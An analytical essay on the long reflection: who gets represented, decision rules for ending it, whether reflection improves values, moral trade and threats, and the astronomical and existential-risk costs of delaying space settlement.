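A long reflection could easily leave out dissenters. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience. Schliesser also complains that MacAskill's history of abolition concentrates on a small group of Quaker campaigners and includes little about the Haitian revolution or other political violence. Enslaved people had almost no part in the debates of the societies that enslaved them, so many could make themselves heard only by resisting. A reflection limited to calm debate might miss the people it was harming most.

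Future people can't take part. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay critical of effective altruism, quotes MacAskill's answer that we cannot give them real political power but can give them consideration, acting as their trustees. Who will exist depends on what humanity decides about settlement, so a trustee would need to know whether to speak for everyone who could exist or only for those who will exist whatever it decides. That is a question in population ethics, and answering it is one of the purposes of the long reflection.

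Animals and digital minds raise the same difficulty. The *Long Reflection Reading List* asks whether humanity should divide the reachable universe among people or among all moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), perhaps with larger shares for some than for others. Its compiler, Aldred, looked for serious discussion of this question and found almost none. If there were three farmed animals for every person, and every person and animal got an equal share, humans would control only a quarter of the total, and someone would have to manage the rest for the animals. Digital minds could speak for themselves, but giving votes to minds that can copy themselves would be hard to reverse.

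No rule of representation is neutral between moral views, so any rule adopted at the start should be easy to change. An assembly of humans could at first include advocates for animals and digital minds who can speak and propose motions but not vote. It could give these advocates votes later if the arguments support it.

### Ways of ending it

Ord and MacAskill hope for agreement but accept compromise as a fallback. With a compromise, the result could depend on the decision rule as much as on the arguments.

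Suppose 100 planets are available, and each can have the small settlement from the earlier example (10 people with a welfare of 10), the large one (50 people with a welfare of 3), or nobody. People hold three moral views:

- 40% accept the total view. They prefer large settlements, then small ones, then empty planets.
- 35% accept a critical level of 4. They prefer small settlements, then empty planets, then large ones.
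- 25% care only about preventing extreme suffering, and think each extra person adds the same risk of it. They prefer empty planets, then small settlements, then large ones.

Nobody may settle a planet until the vote is over.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The option with the most first choices wins | 100 large | 40% put it first, more than any other option |
| Settlement needs consensus | 100 empty | Some people object to each kind of settlement |
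| Settlement needs a two-thirds majority | 100 small | 75% prefer small settlements to empty planets, but only 40% prefer large ones |
| Moral parliament | Probably 100 small | Small settlements beat each alternative in a direct vote |
| Equal shares without trade | 40 large, 35 small, 25 empty | Each group does what it likes with its own planets |
| Equal shares with trade | Probably 100 small | All three groups prefer this to the division |

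Under a consensus rule, the planets stay empty unless everyone agrees to settle them. This sounds like the fairest rule, but it gives the smallest group, which wants the planets left empty, what it wants. A supermajority rule has a weaker form of the same bias. If settlement needed 80% support instead of two thirds, the planets would also stay empty.

In a moral parliament, each moral view holds seats in proportion to people's credence in it, and delegates for the views bargain and vote. A view's share of seats can differ from its share of supporters. Suppose 40% of people favour the total view, 35% the critical level, and 25% the view about suffering. The total view's supporters are only 55% sure of it and give the other 45% of their credence to the critical level, while everyone else is certain. The total view then gets 22% of the seats, the critical level 53%, and the view about suffering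 25%. The critical-level delegates have a majority and no longer need to bargain. The parliament takes account of people's doubts, but it also gives them a reason to pretend to be certain, because admitting doubt reduces the seats their preferred view gets.

Dividing the planets lets every group follow its own view somewhere, but the groups also care about what happens elsewhere. On the total view, the division is worth 40 × 150 + 35 × 100, or 9,500, while small settlements everywhere would be worth 10,000. With a critical level of 4, the division is worth 100 and small settlements everywhere 6,000. For the third group, the division puts 2,350 people at risk of extreme suffering, compared with 1,000 if every planet has a small settlement. All three groups would therefore gain from a deal to build only small settlements, if they could trust each other to keep it.

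If the large settlement had 60 people instead of 50, the division would be worth 10,700 on the total view, and the largest group would reject the deal.

People also need to know when to hold the vote. They could set a date in advance, but nobody knows how long the reflection will take. They could instead wait until hardly anyone is still changing their mind. But that can also happen when a government suppresses debate, so it would be safer to check as well that dissenters can still publish and find an audience.

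### Reflection as a way of governing

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt proposed what he calls good reflective governance, an alternative with no final vote. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* describes it as governance that continually reflects on its own goals, methods and outcomes. The aim is a government that corrects itself well enough to keep improving.

Cotton-Barratt compares this to a basin of attraction, a region that a system tends to stay in once it has entered. For example, suppose each generation of lawmakers repeals half of the bad laws it inherits and passes 10 new ones. The number of bad laws will approach 20 whether the country starts with none or 1,000. If the lawmakers repeal only a tenth, the number will approach 100, and if they repeal none, it will rise forever. In the long run, their ability to find and repeal bad laws matters much more than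 the laws they started with.

Some mistakes make others harder to find. A law that censors critics, for example, makes it harder to find other bad laws. Reflection can also fail because of where it starts. A dictatorship that began with the wrong values could reflect carefully for thousands of years and still miss what matters. Cotton-Barratt worries that some ingredients could be "cancerous" and distort a good process from within, although he worries more about leaving out something essential. He doesn't think anyone yet knows enough to design such a system in detail, so for now he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, and leave the design to people who understand the problem better.

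Reflective governance doesn't require anyone to declare ethics finished, and it suits questions that people can revisit, such as how to treat a new kind of digital mind. But people would still need to wait before irreversible steps, such as letting settlers leave for another galaxy. A reflective government would need a decision rule for each such step, and under any of the rules above, somebody would have to decide who gets a vote.

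## Whether long reflection would lead to better values

A fair procedure and thousands of years of thought might still leave people with values no better than the ones they started with. Premise 4 of the argument for waiting, that reflection makes moral errors less likely, combines three claims: that there is a correct moral view, or one that people would endorse after enough thought; that enough people would come to agree on it; and that they would act on it. The third doesn't follow from the second, since some doctors smoke even though they agree that smoking is harmful.

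The earlier example, in which reflection raises the chance of a right choice from 0.5 to 0.8, assumed that all three claims are true. Suppose instead that each claim has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, and that reflection makes no difference if any of them is false. The chance that all three are true is then about 34%, and reflection raises the overall chance of a right choice only to about 0.6. Waiting is then worthwhile only if humanity's chance of surviving the wait is above 83%, rather than 62.5%.

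In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill examine whether people would come to agree on what is good and pursue it. They had already argued, in *No Easy Eutopia*, that only a narrow range of futures comes near the best possible. But people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it, just as engineers can build aircraft even though hardly any arrangement of metal can fly. The hopeful possibility is WAM-convergence, meaning widespread, accurate and motivational agreement on what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

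The relevant motivation is wanting to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting to promote the good *de dicto*. A person with this motivation who gives money to the poor will switch if she learns that something else would do more good, whereas a person who simply cares about poor people will keep giving to them. People who lack this motivation may follow a long moral debate with interest without changing what they do.

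### What "better" means

For a moral realist, values improve when they move closer to the truth, whether or not anybody likes the result. Anti-realists need a different standard. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Future people's values are then better the more they resemble yours today, so reflection that leads them away from what you want makes things worse. No society could satisfy everyone by this standard, because people want different things. For example, most people care much more about whether they themselves starve than about whether strangers do.

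More refined subjectivists judge your values by what an idealised version of you would want. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor uses these idealised values to explain how an anti-realist can be wrong about morality. He thinks his own views have changed through logical arguments and deep intuitions rather than at random, and he hopes future changes will come about the same way. On this account, reflection improves your values if it brings them closer to your idealised ones. But people's idealised values may differ, so a change in public opinion could be an improvement by your standard and a loss by someone else's.

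### Why present agreement is weak evidence

Humans may not already share their basic values, so correcting their mistakes may not be enough to bring them to agreement. Almost everybody does think that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many disputes that look moral are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

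Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with their point about rival accounts of wellbeing, that people agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal. With better technology, a hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience is good in itself, might favour uniform bliss in which people have hardly any desires left. But someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want would see little value in it.

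People also have practical reasons to agree with those around them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries likewise gave up the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. In such cases people first went along because of pressure from the powerful, and later came to sincerely believe the practice was wrong.

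The other problem is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. In a short summary of the essay, MacAskill compares them to two walkers who start from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

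The full essay describes reflection as a partly random walk through the space of moral views. In a purely random walk, the distance from the start typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps of one metre a walker will be about 100 metres away. On this model, two people who began with almost the same values would drift further apart the longer they reflected.

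This assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Suppose that after each one-metre step, a walker also closes a tenth of the distance to a landmark. The typical distance from the landmark then levels off at about two metres. If good arguments attract people to one moral view this strongly, their views will stay close even after thousands of years. So the random walk explains why agreement today is weak evidence about agreement later, but it doesn't show whether the attraction exists.

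### Why past moral progress might stop

Moral views have changed in similar ways in many countries. According to the World Values Survey, as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, people tend to care less about tradition and survival and more about secular reasoning and self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If education and better thinking caused these changes, more of both might bring further progress.

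Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to win, and modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal societies may have prospered because their values suited an industrial economy, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have become more alike because that made trade easier and war less likely. If any of these explanations is right, we shouldn't expect moral progress to continue. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* likewise concludes that a historical trend towards agreement isn't enough to defend moral realism, and that realists also need a genuine history of how the agreement came about.

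The amount of progress is also disputable. On the total view, the fall in family size may have been an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. Both examples depend on contested moral views, but people with other views could give similar examples.

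Even real moral progress may have depended on mistreated groups defending their own interests, which won't help with the remaining problems. Women, workers and oppressed minorities won rights largely by arguing, striking and organising. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. A company could also design digital minds that enjoy serving it and never complain, whether or not serving it is good for them. A long reflection would need people to raise such questions on others' behalf, and it might also need to protect those people when the answers are unpopular.

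### The case against convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, people might agree on the correct view but not want to follow it. If realism is false, people would want to follow their own views but probably wouldn't agree with each other.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view could be very strange, since nothing guarantees that it fits what humans like. Philosophers disagree about whether learning it would motivate people to follow it. Internalists hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation not to do it. If they are right, people who suspect that the truth would require large sacrifices have a reason not to find out, much as someone might avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Externalists hold that you can believe an act is wrong and be no less willing to do it. In that case, everyone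 might learn the truth and behave as before.

If there are no moral facts, as anti-realists hold, people's idealised values depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest total happiness, must still decide which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The options include experiences no human has ever had. Without moral facts, nothing makes it likely that both will make the same choices. If they don't, each may think the other's ideal future wastes most of its resources. They must also decide how much weight to give intuitions against simple theories, and how far to let reflection take them from what they want now.

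Many people hold a middle view, that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either broad agreement or almost no agreement. They think shared human preferences are too vague to single out the best experiences from the many possible ones. Anything that could, such as a decisive argument or a kind of experience whose goodness is obvious to anyone who has it, would probably lead aliens and AIs to the same conclusion.

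Superintelligent advisers might help people reach better values by correcting factual mistakes, finding new arguments, and simulating millions of years of reflection from different starting points. But people could ask only how to get what they already want, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook. If an adviser told you that after aeons of reflection you would spend the money for your partner's birthday present on strangers, you would probably still buy the present. An argument that would persuade you after a million years may also make no sense to you now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

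Wealth might help too, because people who have everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. So far the evidence is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Better technology could also give them new ways to spend on themselves, such as collecting galaxies or living in bliss for ever longer periods.

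The realist half of the argument is weaker against a long reflection than against a rapid transition to advanced AI. People wouldn't have to grasp unfamiliar ideas quickly, because each generation could grow up with ideas that its grandparents found strange, as people do now. But the same gradual process could make a mistaken view seem normal. More time also doesn't solve the anti-realist's problem, since people who start with different values may develop those different values more fully.

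The dilemma also depends on the assumption that few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best might still be pleased with each other's preferred futures if they thought a good enough future was nearly as valuable as a perfect one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should act mainly on the assumption that broad moral convergence is possible, even though it might not be. Someone who expects no convergence might instead seek power, so that at least their own values count. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, if you hold a billionth of the world's power and increase your share a hundredfold, you raise the value of the future, by your standards, by about one part in a million of what it would be if you controlled everything. If broad convergence is possible, a career spent improving humanity's prospects could plausibly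 do more than that.

### Moral trade

People who never agree about morality can still make deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Because their donations would roughly cancel out and both like Oxfam, they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead, and each thinks the world is better for it.

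The deal can still work if the two sides disagree about some facts. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each think their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other. Each then thinks the two original donations together are worth the same as $500 for their own side. Giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better as long as each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

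Much larger gains might be possible in space. Suppose one group owns 90% of each of 100 galaxies, and another owns the remaining 10%. The larger group wants a pleasant, traditional society in the Milky Way. It values having all of the Milky Way at 99 points and the other 99 galaxies together at 1. The smaller group holds the total view and values each galaxy at 1 point.

| | Value to the larger group | Value to the smaller group |
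|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its shares | 90 | 10 |
| The larger group takes the Milky Way and the smaller group takes the rest | 99 | 99 |

Both groups get nearly everything they want, although one started with only a tenth of the resources. With these numbers, the larger group gains from the swap as long as the smaller one owns more than 1% of each galaxy. The larger group might also demand some of the distant galaxies, but there would be plenty left to bargain over. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade, where at least one group has found roughly the right values, is the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

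The swap works because the larger group cares little about distant galaxies. If its preferences were linear, so that twice as many galaxies were always twice as good, there would be nothing to gain from swapping. Two groups with linear preferences could still gain if the same galaxy could serve them both. Hedonists might share one with people who value wisdom, and fill it with beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group has 50 galaxies, and a galaxy it has to itself is worth one point. If a shared galaxy gave each group 80% of that value, sharing all 100 would raise each group's total from 50 points to 80. If it gave them only 40%, sharing would lower each total to 40.

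Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such overlap to be rare among views that are very specific about the best use of resources. They also expect linear preferences to become more common, since rich people will have satisfied their other wants. Their rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up only about one in 100 of those with linear preferences. Without shared goods, altruists who had found the right values would control only a small part of what everyone was competing for.

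Trade also requires trust. Ord's other main example is Victoria, a vegetarian who agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. Each has to believe that the other is keeping the deal, which receipts or a deposit can help show. Each also has to believe that the other wouldn't have done their part anyway, which is much harder to check. In the 2000 and 2004 US elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes, or offer to, between supporters of Al Gore or John Kerry and supporters of smaller candidates. But a site for cancelling out opposing political donations shut down in 2012 before it could cancel any. Superintelligent systems might write contracts that nobody could break, but those contracts wouldn't show whether Paul would have stopped eating meat anyway.

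### Threats and the value of the future

The same uncertainty about what people would otherwise have done makes threats possible. Paul could pretend he was about to open a factory farm and ask Victoria to pay him not to. If she refused, he might open it to show he was serious. In an ordinary moral trade, both sides think the world is better than if they had never met, but after a threat the victim thinks it is worse, whether they pay or not.

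A few threats, if carried out, could cancel out a great deal of good. Suppose people make 99 of 100 galaxies excellent and fill the last with misery to carry out a threat. If a galaxy of misery is 100 times as bad as an excellent galaxy is good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may lose most of their resources to extortion because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

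How much this matters depends on the moral view, especially on whether value has an upper limit and how good and bad combine. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

| Moral view | People carry out some threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, bad is subtracted from good first, and bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Likely | Likely |
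| The same, but bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad are counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Unlikely, unless the view can share resources with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely, with the same exception |

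Preventing threats would therefore help on most of these views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying even if it requires some sacrifice. They aren't sure that all the groups would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They also say they haven't studied threats closely, and that researchers publish little about them because spreading the idea could make threats more common.

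Trade can also fail for more ordinary reasons. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will hold the right values. A majority can also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill's example is MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit, though a hedonist might consider them the best goods money can buy.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and trade led him to raise this estimate to closer to 10%, and he settled on 5–10% after analysing them in more depth. That figure leaves out the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, an omission he calls a big caveat.

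The estimate depends heavily on whether people aim at the good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum critique, points out that if the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only about 10⁻²⁰ of what is possible. If each factor is a random number averaging one half, as in the earlier toy model, 67 factors bring the expected product below that. But suppose there is a 10% chance that people steer towards a future 60% as good as the best. That alone gives an expected value of 6% of the best, even if all other futures are worthless. The case for a long reflection is that it would raise this chance. MacAskill's figure doesn't measure by how much, because it averages over futures with and without a long reflection.

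### Human flaws and lack of time

Dai thinks the main obstacle lies in people themselves. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published in July 2026, Dai lists eight flaws that look hard to fix even with AI assistance or higher intelligence:

- People have no workable moral framework, because all the main ethical theories have serious problems.
- They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
- They don't realise how bad they are at it.
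- They often treat morality as a contest for status, in which careful thought counts against them.
- They want power and status, which not everyone can have, and rarely discuss this when they plan for the future.
- Flattery, hero worship, infatuation and plausible arguments easily lead them astray.
- They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.
- They don't see how flawed they are overall, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

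Dai cites FTX and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as evidence of overconfidence. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he wanted to make money for good causes, and the institute hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. People with these flaws might become more certain of a mistake if they had an extra thousand years to reflect.

Some readers disputed the list. One thought FTX was a case of fraud and bad incentives more than bad philosophy, and saw large-scale coordination as the real bottleneck. This reader also argued that the desire for status motivates useful work, so removing it might do harm. Another thought that people behave better than they used to mainly because technology has made it easier, since the rich no longer need slaves and cameras make cruelty more embarrassing. If so, people themselves haven't changed much, and more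 time won't change them.

Ord replied that he sympathised with most of Dai's concerns but wasn't fully convinced. He wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful claim, since it doesn't say whom humans are being compared with. He bases his optimism on the last three thousand years of moral progress, and he thinks that with the traps removed and enough time, "we should get there".

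Dai's own hope rests on the same history. Dai agrees that people have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, but calls that progress mysterious. Without knowing what caused it, nobody can be sure that a long reflection would preserve the cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill's alternative explanations are a problem for both Ord and Dai. Three thousand years of messy progress is the only long record available, and it is some evidence that people can correct themselves, although it includes long periods when they failed to do so.

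Ord and Dai disagree more sharply about what should come first. Ord would make humanity secure before the reflection begins. Dai fears that people who had not yet corrected their flaws would derail it, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

A simple calculation suggests that both could be partly right. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that people derail the reflection. The chance of getting through 1,000 years is then about 37%, so a reflection that never corrected these flaws would probably fail. But if people corrected themselves fast enough to halve the yearly risk every century, the chance would rise to about 82%. Humanity could therefore start with its flaws, as long as it fixed them before they caused irreversible mistakes. Ord assumes this is possible, because he believes traps would develop slowly enough for people to notice.

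### Whether idealised values are settled

Ord and Dai both hope that reflection would eventually reach an answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this is true even of one person's values, because someone has to decide which process of reflection counts as ideal. If you choose the process that appeals to you now, your present preferences may conflict or contain the mistakes you hoped to correct. If you choose the process your idealised self would choose, your reasoning is circular, because you need the process to find out who that self is. More information doesn't solve the problem either, since subjectivists think facts alone can't determine what anyone should want.

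*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* quotes Carlsmith's conclusion that your hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value unless you let them, so at some point "you must actively create yourself". Gloor largely agrees. He says someone's values are under-defined if nothing about their beliefs and psychology picks out a single set as theirs. He compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and no amount of research will show which of them is really fit, so someone who wants to be fit eventually has to choose a kind of training.

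Readers of Dai's essay argued over a similar point. One compared a person's true values to the prime factors of an enormous number. You might use the best method you know for a hundred years and still miss a factor, and someone else could prove you wrong by pointing it out. Another replied that a number has its factors whatever method you use, whereas on this kind of anti-realism an answer is right because the process produced it. The comparison works well for a realist, but for an anti-realist it works only where people already have a goal that they could misunderstand.

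How much someone can gain from reflection therefore depends partly on what they already believe. Gloor imagines the possible moral views as mountains in fog. A person who sees only fog should wait for it to clear, in case there is one great mountain behind it. A person who can see several mountains and has already chosen one could lose something by reopening the question, because further reflection might lead them to abandon a goal they care about without showing it was mistaken. Many people are between these cases, sure that cruelty is wrong but unsure whether a larger population is better.

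### Goods that cannot be combined

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises a different doubt, based on the work of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin, a value pluralist, thought there are many genuine goods and that some exclude each other. Stocker's examples are Athens, where a broad body of citizens took part in politics and had considerable freedom, and Sparta, where kings and aristocrats ruled and military service was compulsory. People can admire the freedom of one and the discipline of the other, but no city could have had both in full. Stocker adds that no one in two thousand years has built a state on the classical ideal without violating Christian morality.

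Different value systems may still share some principles, such as the Golden Rule of treating others as you would want to be treated. Stocker thinks this is far too little to design a civilisation with. A long reflection would have to find the best way to organise society, and if Berlin is right there may be several, each attractive to different reasonable people.

Pluralism is compatible with moral realism. Freedom and discipline could both be good whatever anyone thinks of them, and careful thought could show people goods they had overlooked, but it couldn't give them a single ranking that settles every conflict. Stocker concludes that the long reflection is pointless because there is no great answer to discover. But Ord never required a single answer, and planned for people to look for the best conciliation between views if some disputes remained. A civilisation with many planets could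 also have room for both an Athens and a Sparta, unlike a single Greek city, though that wouldn't satisfy an Athenian who objected to compulsory service anywhere or a Spartan who thought every child needed it.

Stocker also doubts that philosophers do their best work in safe isolation. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, and could write it only because he had lived through the war. Philosophers in a long reflection would have their own society to defend, as Aristotle did. If reaching safety had meant creating and destroying trillions of AI minds, they might be slow to conclude that those minds mattered.

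### What people could gain without a single answer

Even if nobody finds a single best set of values, people could use a long reflection to correct factual errors. Suppose one group opposes settling other star systems because it expects settlers to create vast numbers of suffering minds, and another group supports it because it doesn't expect this. Research on consciousness and on how settlements would be governed might end the dispute without either group changing its values. People could also find contradictions in their own views and decide which belief to give up.

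Reflection could also rule out some futures. Someone's idealised values may not settle whether to favour art, friendship or scientific discovery, but if every reasonable way of reflecting leads them to reject torture, they can still know that a world of torture would be a mistake. One reader of Dai's essay suggested starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and never pursuing any one set of values to its limit. The same reader considered tying future decisions to what people valued in 2026, then noticed that earlier societies using this rule would have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

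Reflection would also help groups compromise. The groups in the galaxy example could make their deal only because they knew how much they cared about the Milky Way and how little they cared about other galaxies. Most people today have no idea what they would want from a hundred galaxies. If people divided the galaxies now, they might accept a deal that looked fair and later find they had given away what mattered most to them.

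None of this requires people to agree about ethics. Scientists might settle the important facts within a few centuries, and negotiators could work out many of the trades soon afterwards. Someone who expects only these benefits has a good reason to delay star settlement for a while, but not to wait 10,000 years. The case for the longest reflections depends on the hope that people's values would keep improving after the facts were settled.

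## What delay would cost

How long humanity should wait depends on what it would lose in each extra century as well as what it would learn. Premise 5 of the argument for waiting is that humanity would lose little by the delay compared with what it would lose through a moral error. MacAskill supports this premise by comparing a million years with the lifetime of the stars, but that comparison covers only one of four downsides of delay, the resources that become unreachable while people think. The other three are that a catastrophe could strike during the wait, people alive in the meantime might die for lack of technology that humanity had put off, and people's values might get worse.

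### Galaxies and starlight

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) measured the first cost in human lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star can support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. The loss is larger if people can live as computer simulations. Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. On these assumptions, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives.

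In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Ćirković had arrived at an even larger figure, about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century. He based it on how much information a civilisation could process with a tenth of the energy that the supercluster's stars give off as light. Bostrom objected that no known technology comes near the efficiency this requires.

Ćirković imagines a civilisation that believes it has unlimited time and so puts art and personal development ahead of space travel. Its astronomers then discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which limits how far anyone can ever travel, and the civilisation has to hurry. Human astronomers had recently made the same discovery. Ćirković warned that an "overly conservative approach" to settling space might lose a substantial fraction of all the conscious experience humanity could have had.

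Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own figures. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 10 million years is only 1% of a billion, so for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians should put safety first and hardly worry about speed. His figures measure the cost of starting an expansion late. The reference page *Astronomical waste* points out that people often use his title instead for the cost of an expansion that fails or goes wrong.

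*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates the loss of galaxies more exactly. Humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, which lie within 16.5 billion light years of Earth. Space is expanding too fast for even light from Earth to reach anything farther away. This boundary closes in by about one light year per year, and about three galaxies pass beyond it each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. The first row below applies this rate to a 10,000-year reflection, and the losses in the other rows are Ord's. The last column shows how much more good people would have to do in each remaining galaxy to make up for the loss.

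| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Improvement needed in each remaining galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 400% |

In *The Precipice*, Ord had already argued that these losses give humanity no reason for a "grand strategy of haste". A year of delay makes up for the loss if it improves what people later do in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. The same calculation explains the upper bound of millions of years that Ord gave in his reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*. With a longer delay, humanity would begin to lose appreciable fractions of its future.

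The starlight in Ćirković's calculation may matter even less. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that learned to use black holes would therefore lose little from the starlight wasted before it arrived. It might also put off most of its computing for hundreds of billions of years, because the universe is cooling and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since nobody knows whether machines could work reliably at such low temperatures.

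These figures all assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, the limits on travel may not apply, and the figures would need recalculating. But the loss would have to be thousands of times faster than Ord estimates to be a serious objection to waiting 10,000 years.

### Surviving the wait

The risk of catastrophe is a much stronger objection to waiting, because even a small risk each century adds up over thousands of years. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving waits of different lengths if the risk is the same in every century.

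| Existential risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| One in six | 16% | About 1 in 80 million | Practically zero |

Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk applies to this century. He doesn't expect the risk to stay that high for the next hundred centuries, and he puts existential security before the long reflection so that people can reflect in far less danger than they face now. The table also shows that longer reflections would require a much safer world. A risk of 0.1% per century is tolerable for a 10,000-year reflection, but would almost certainly cut short MacAskill's million-year one.

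Only part of this risk counts against waiting: the excess hazard, or the risk that waiting adds to what humanity would face anyway. An asteroid that would kill everyone whether or not they had started to settle the stars adds nothing to it. If a society faces a risk of 0.1% per century while it waits and would face 0.08% if it expanded at once, the excess is 0.02% per century. Over 10,000 years, waiting reduces its chance of survival by about 2 percentage points, although its total risk is nearly 10%.

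The excess hazard therefore depends on how much safer people would be if they spread out. Ćirković thinks civilisations that stay at home are more prone to all sorts of existential risks, and would count this against delay. Ord compares a civilisation with many independent settlements to a species, which can survive the deaths of individual members. But he warns that as long as settlements can reach one another, war or a dangerous ideology could spread between them and cause a disaster across a large region.

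Settling other stars would help most against local disasters, such as an asteroid strike or a pandemic on Earth. It would help less against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there. A self-sufficient town on Mars could survive a pandemic on Earth about as well as one 50 light years away, and it would be close enough to take part in the reflection. A civilisation that spread through the solar system while it waited might therefore face very little extra risk from the delay.

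Ord's version also delays superintelligence, which might protect people against engineered diseases and war. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine the common claim that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will end when civilisation either becomes stable or perishes. They distinguish state risk, which comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from leaving it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these risks against each other for superintelligence and was surprised by how easily a transition risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

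The same trade-off applies to a long reflection. Suppose a superintelligence would remove all remaining existential risk and still leave people free to reflect. If the risk without it were 0.1% per century, people planning to reflect for 10,000 years would be more likely to survive if they built it first, as long as the risk from building it was below about 10%. At 0.01% per century, the threshold falls to about 1%. So the safer humanity can make itself by other means, the stronger the case for Ord's order, in which superintelligence comes after the reflection.

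### When to stop

A simple model shows how the risk of catastrophe limits the length of a reflection. The numbers are only an illustration. Humanity has a 0.1 chance of choosing well if it acts now, and reflection raises this towards 0.5. The improvement is fast at first and then slows down, with about 63% of the remaining gap closing every 1,000 years. After *T* years, the chance of choosing well is

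p(T) = 0.5 − 0.4 × exp(−T/1,000).

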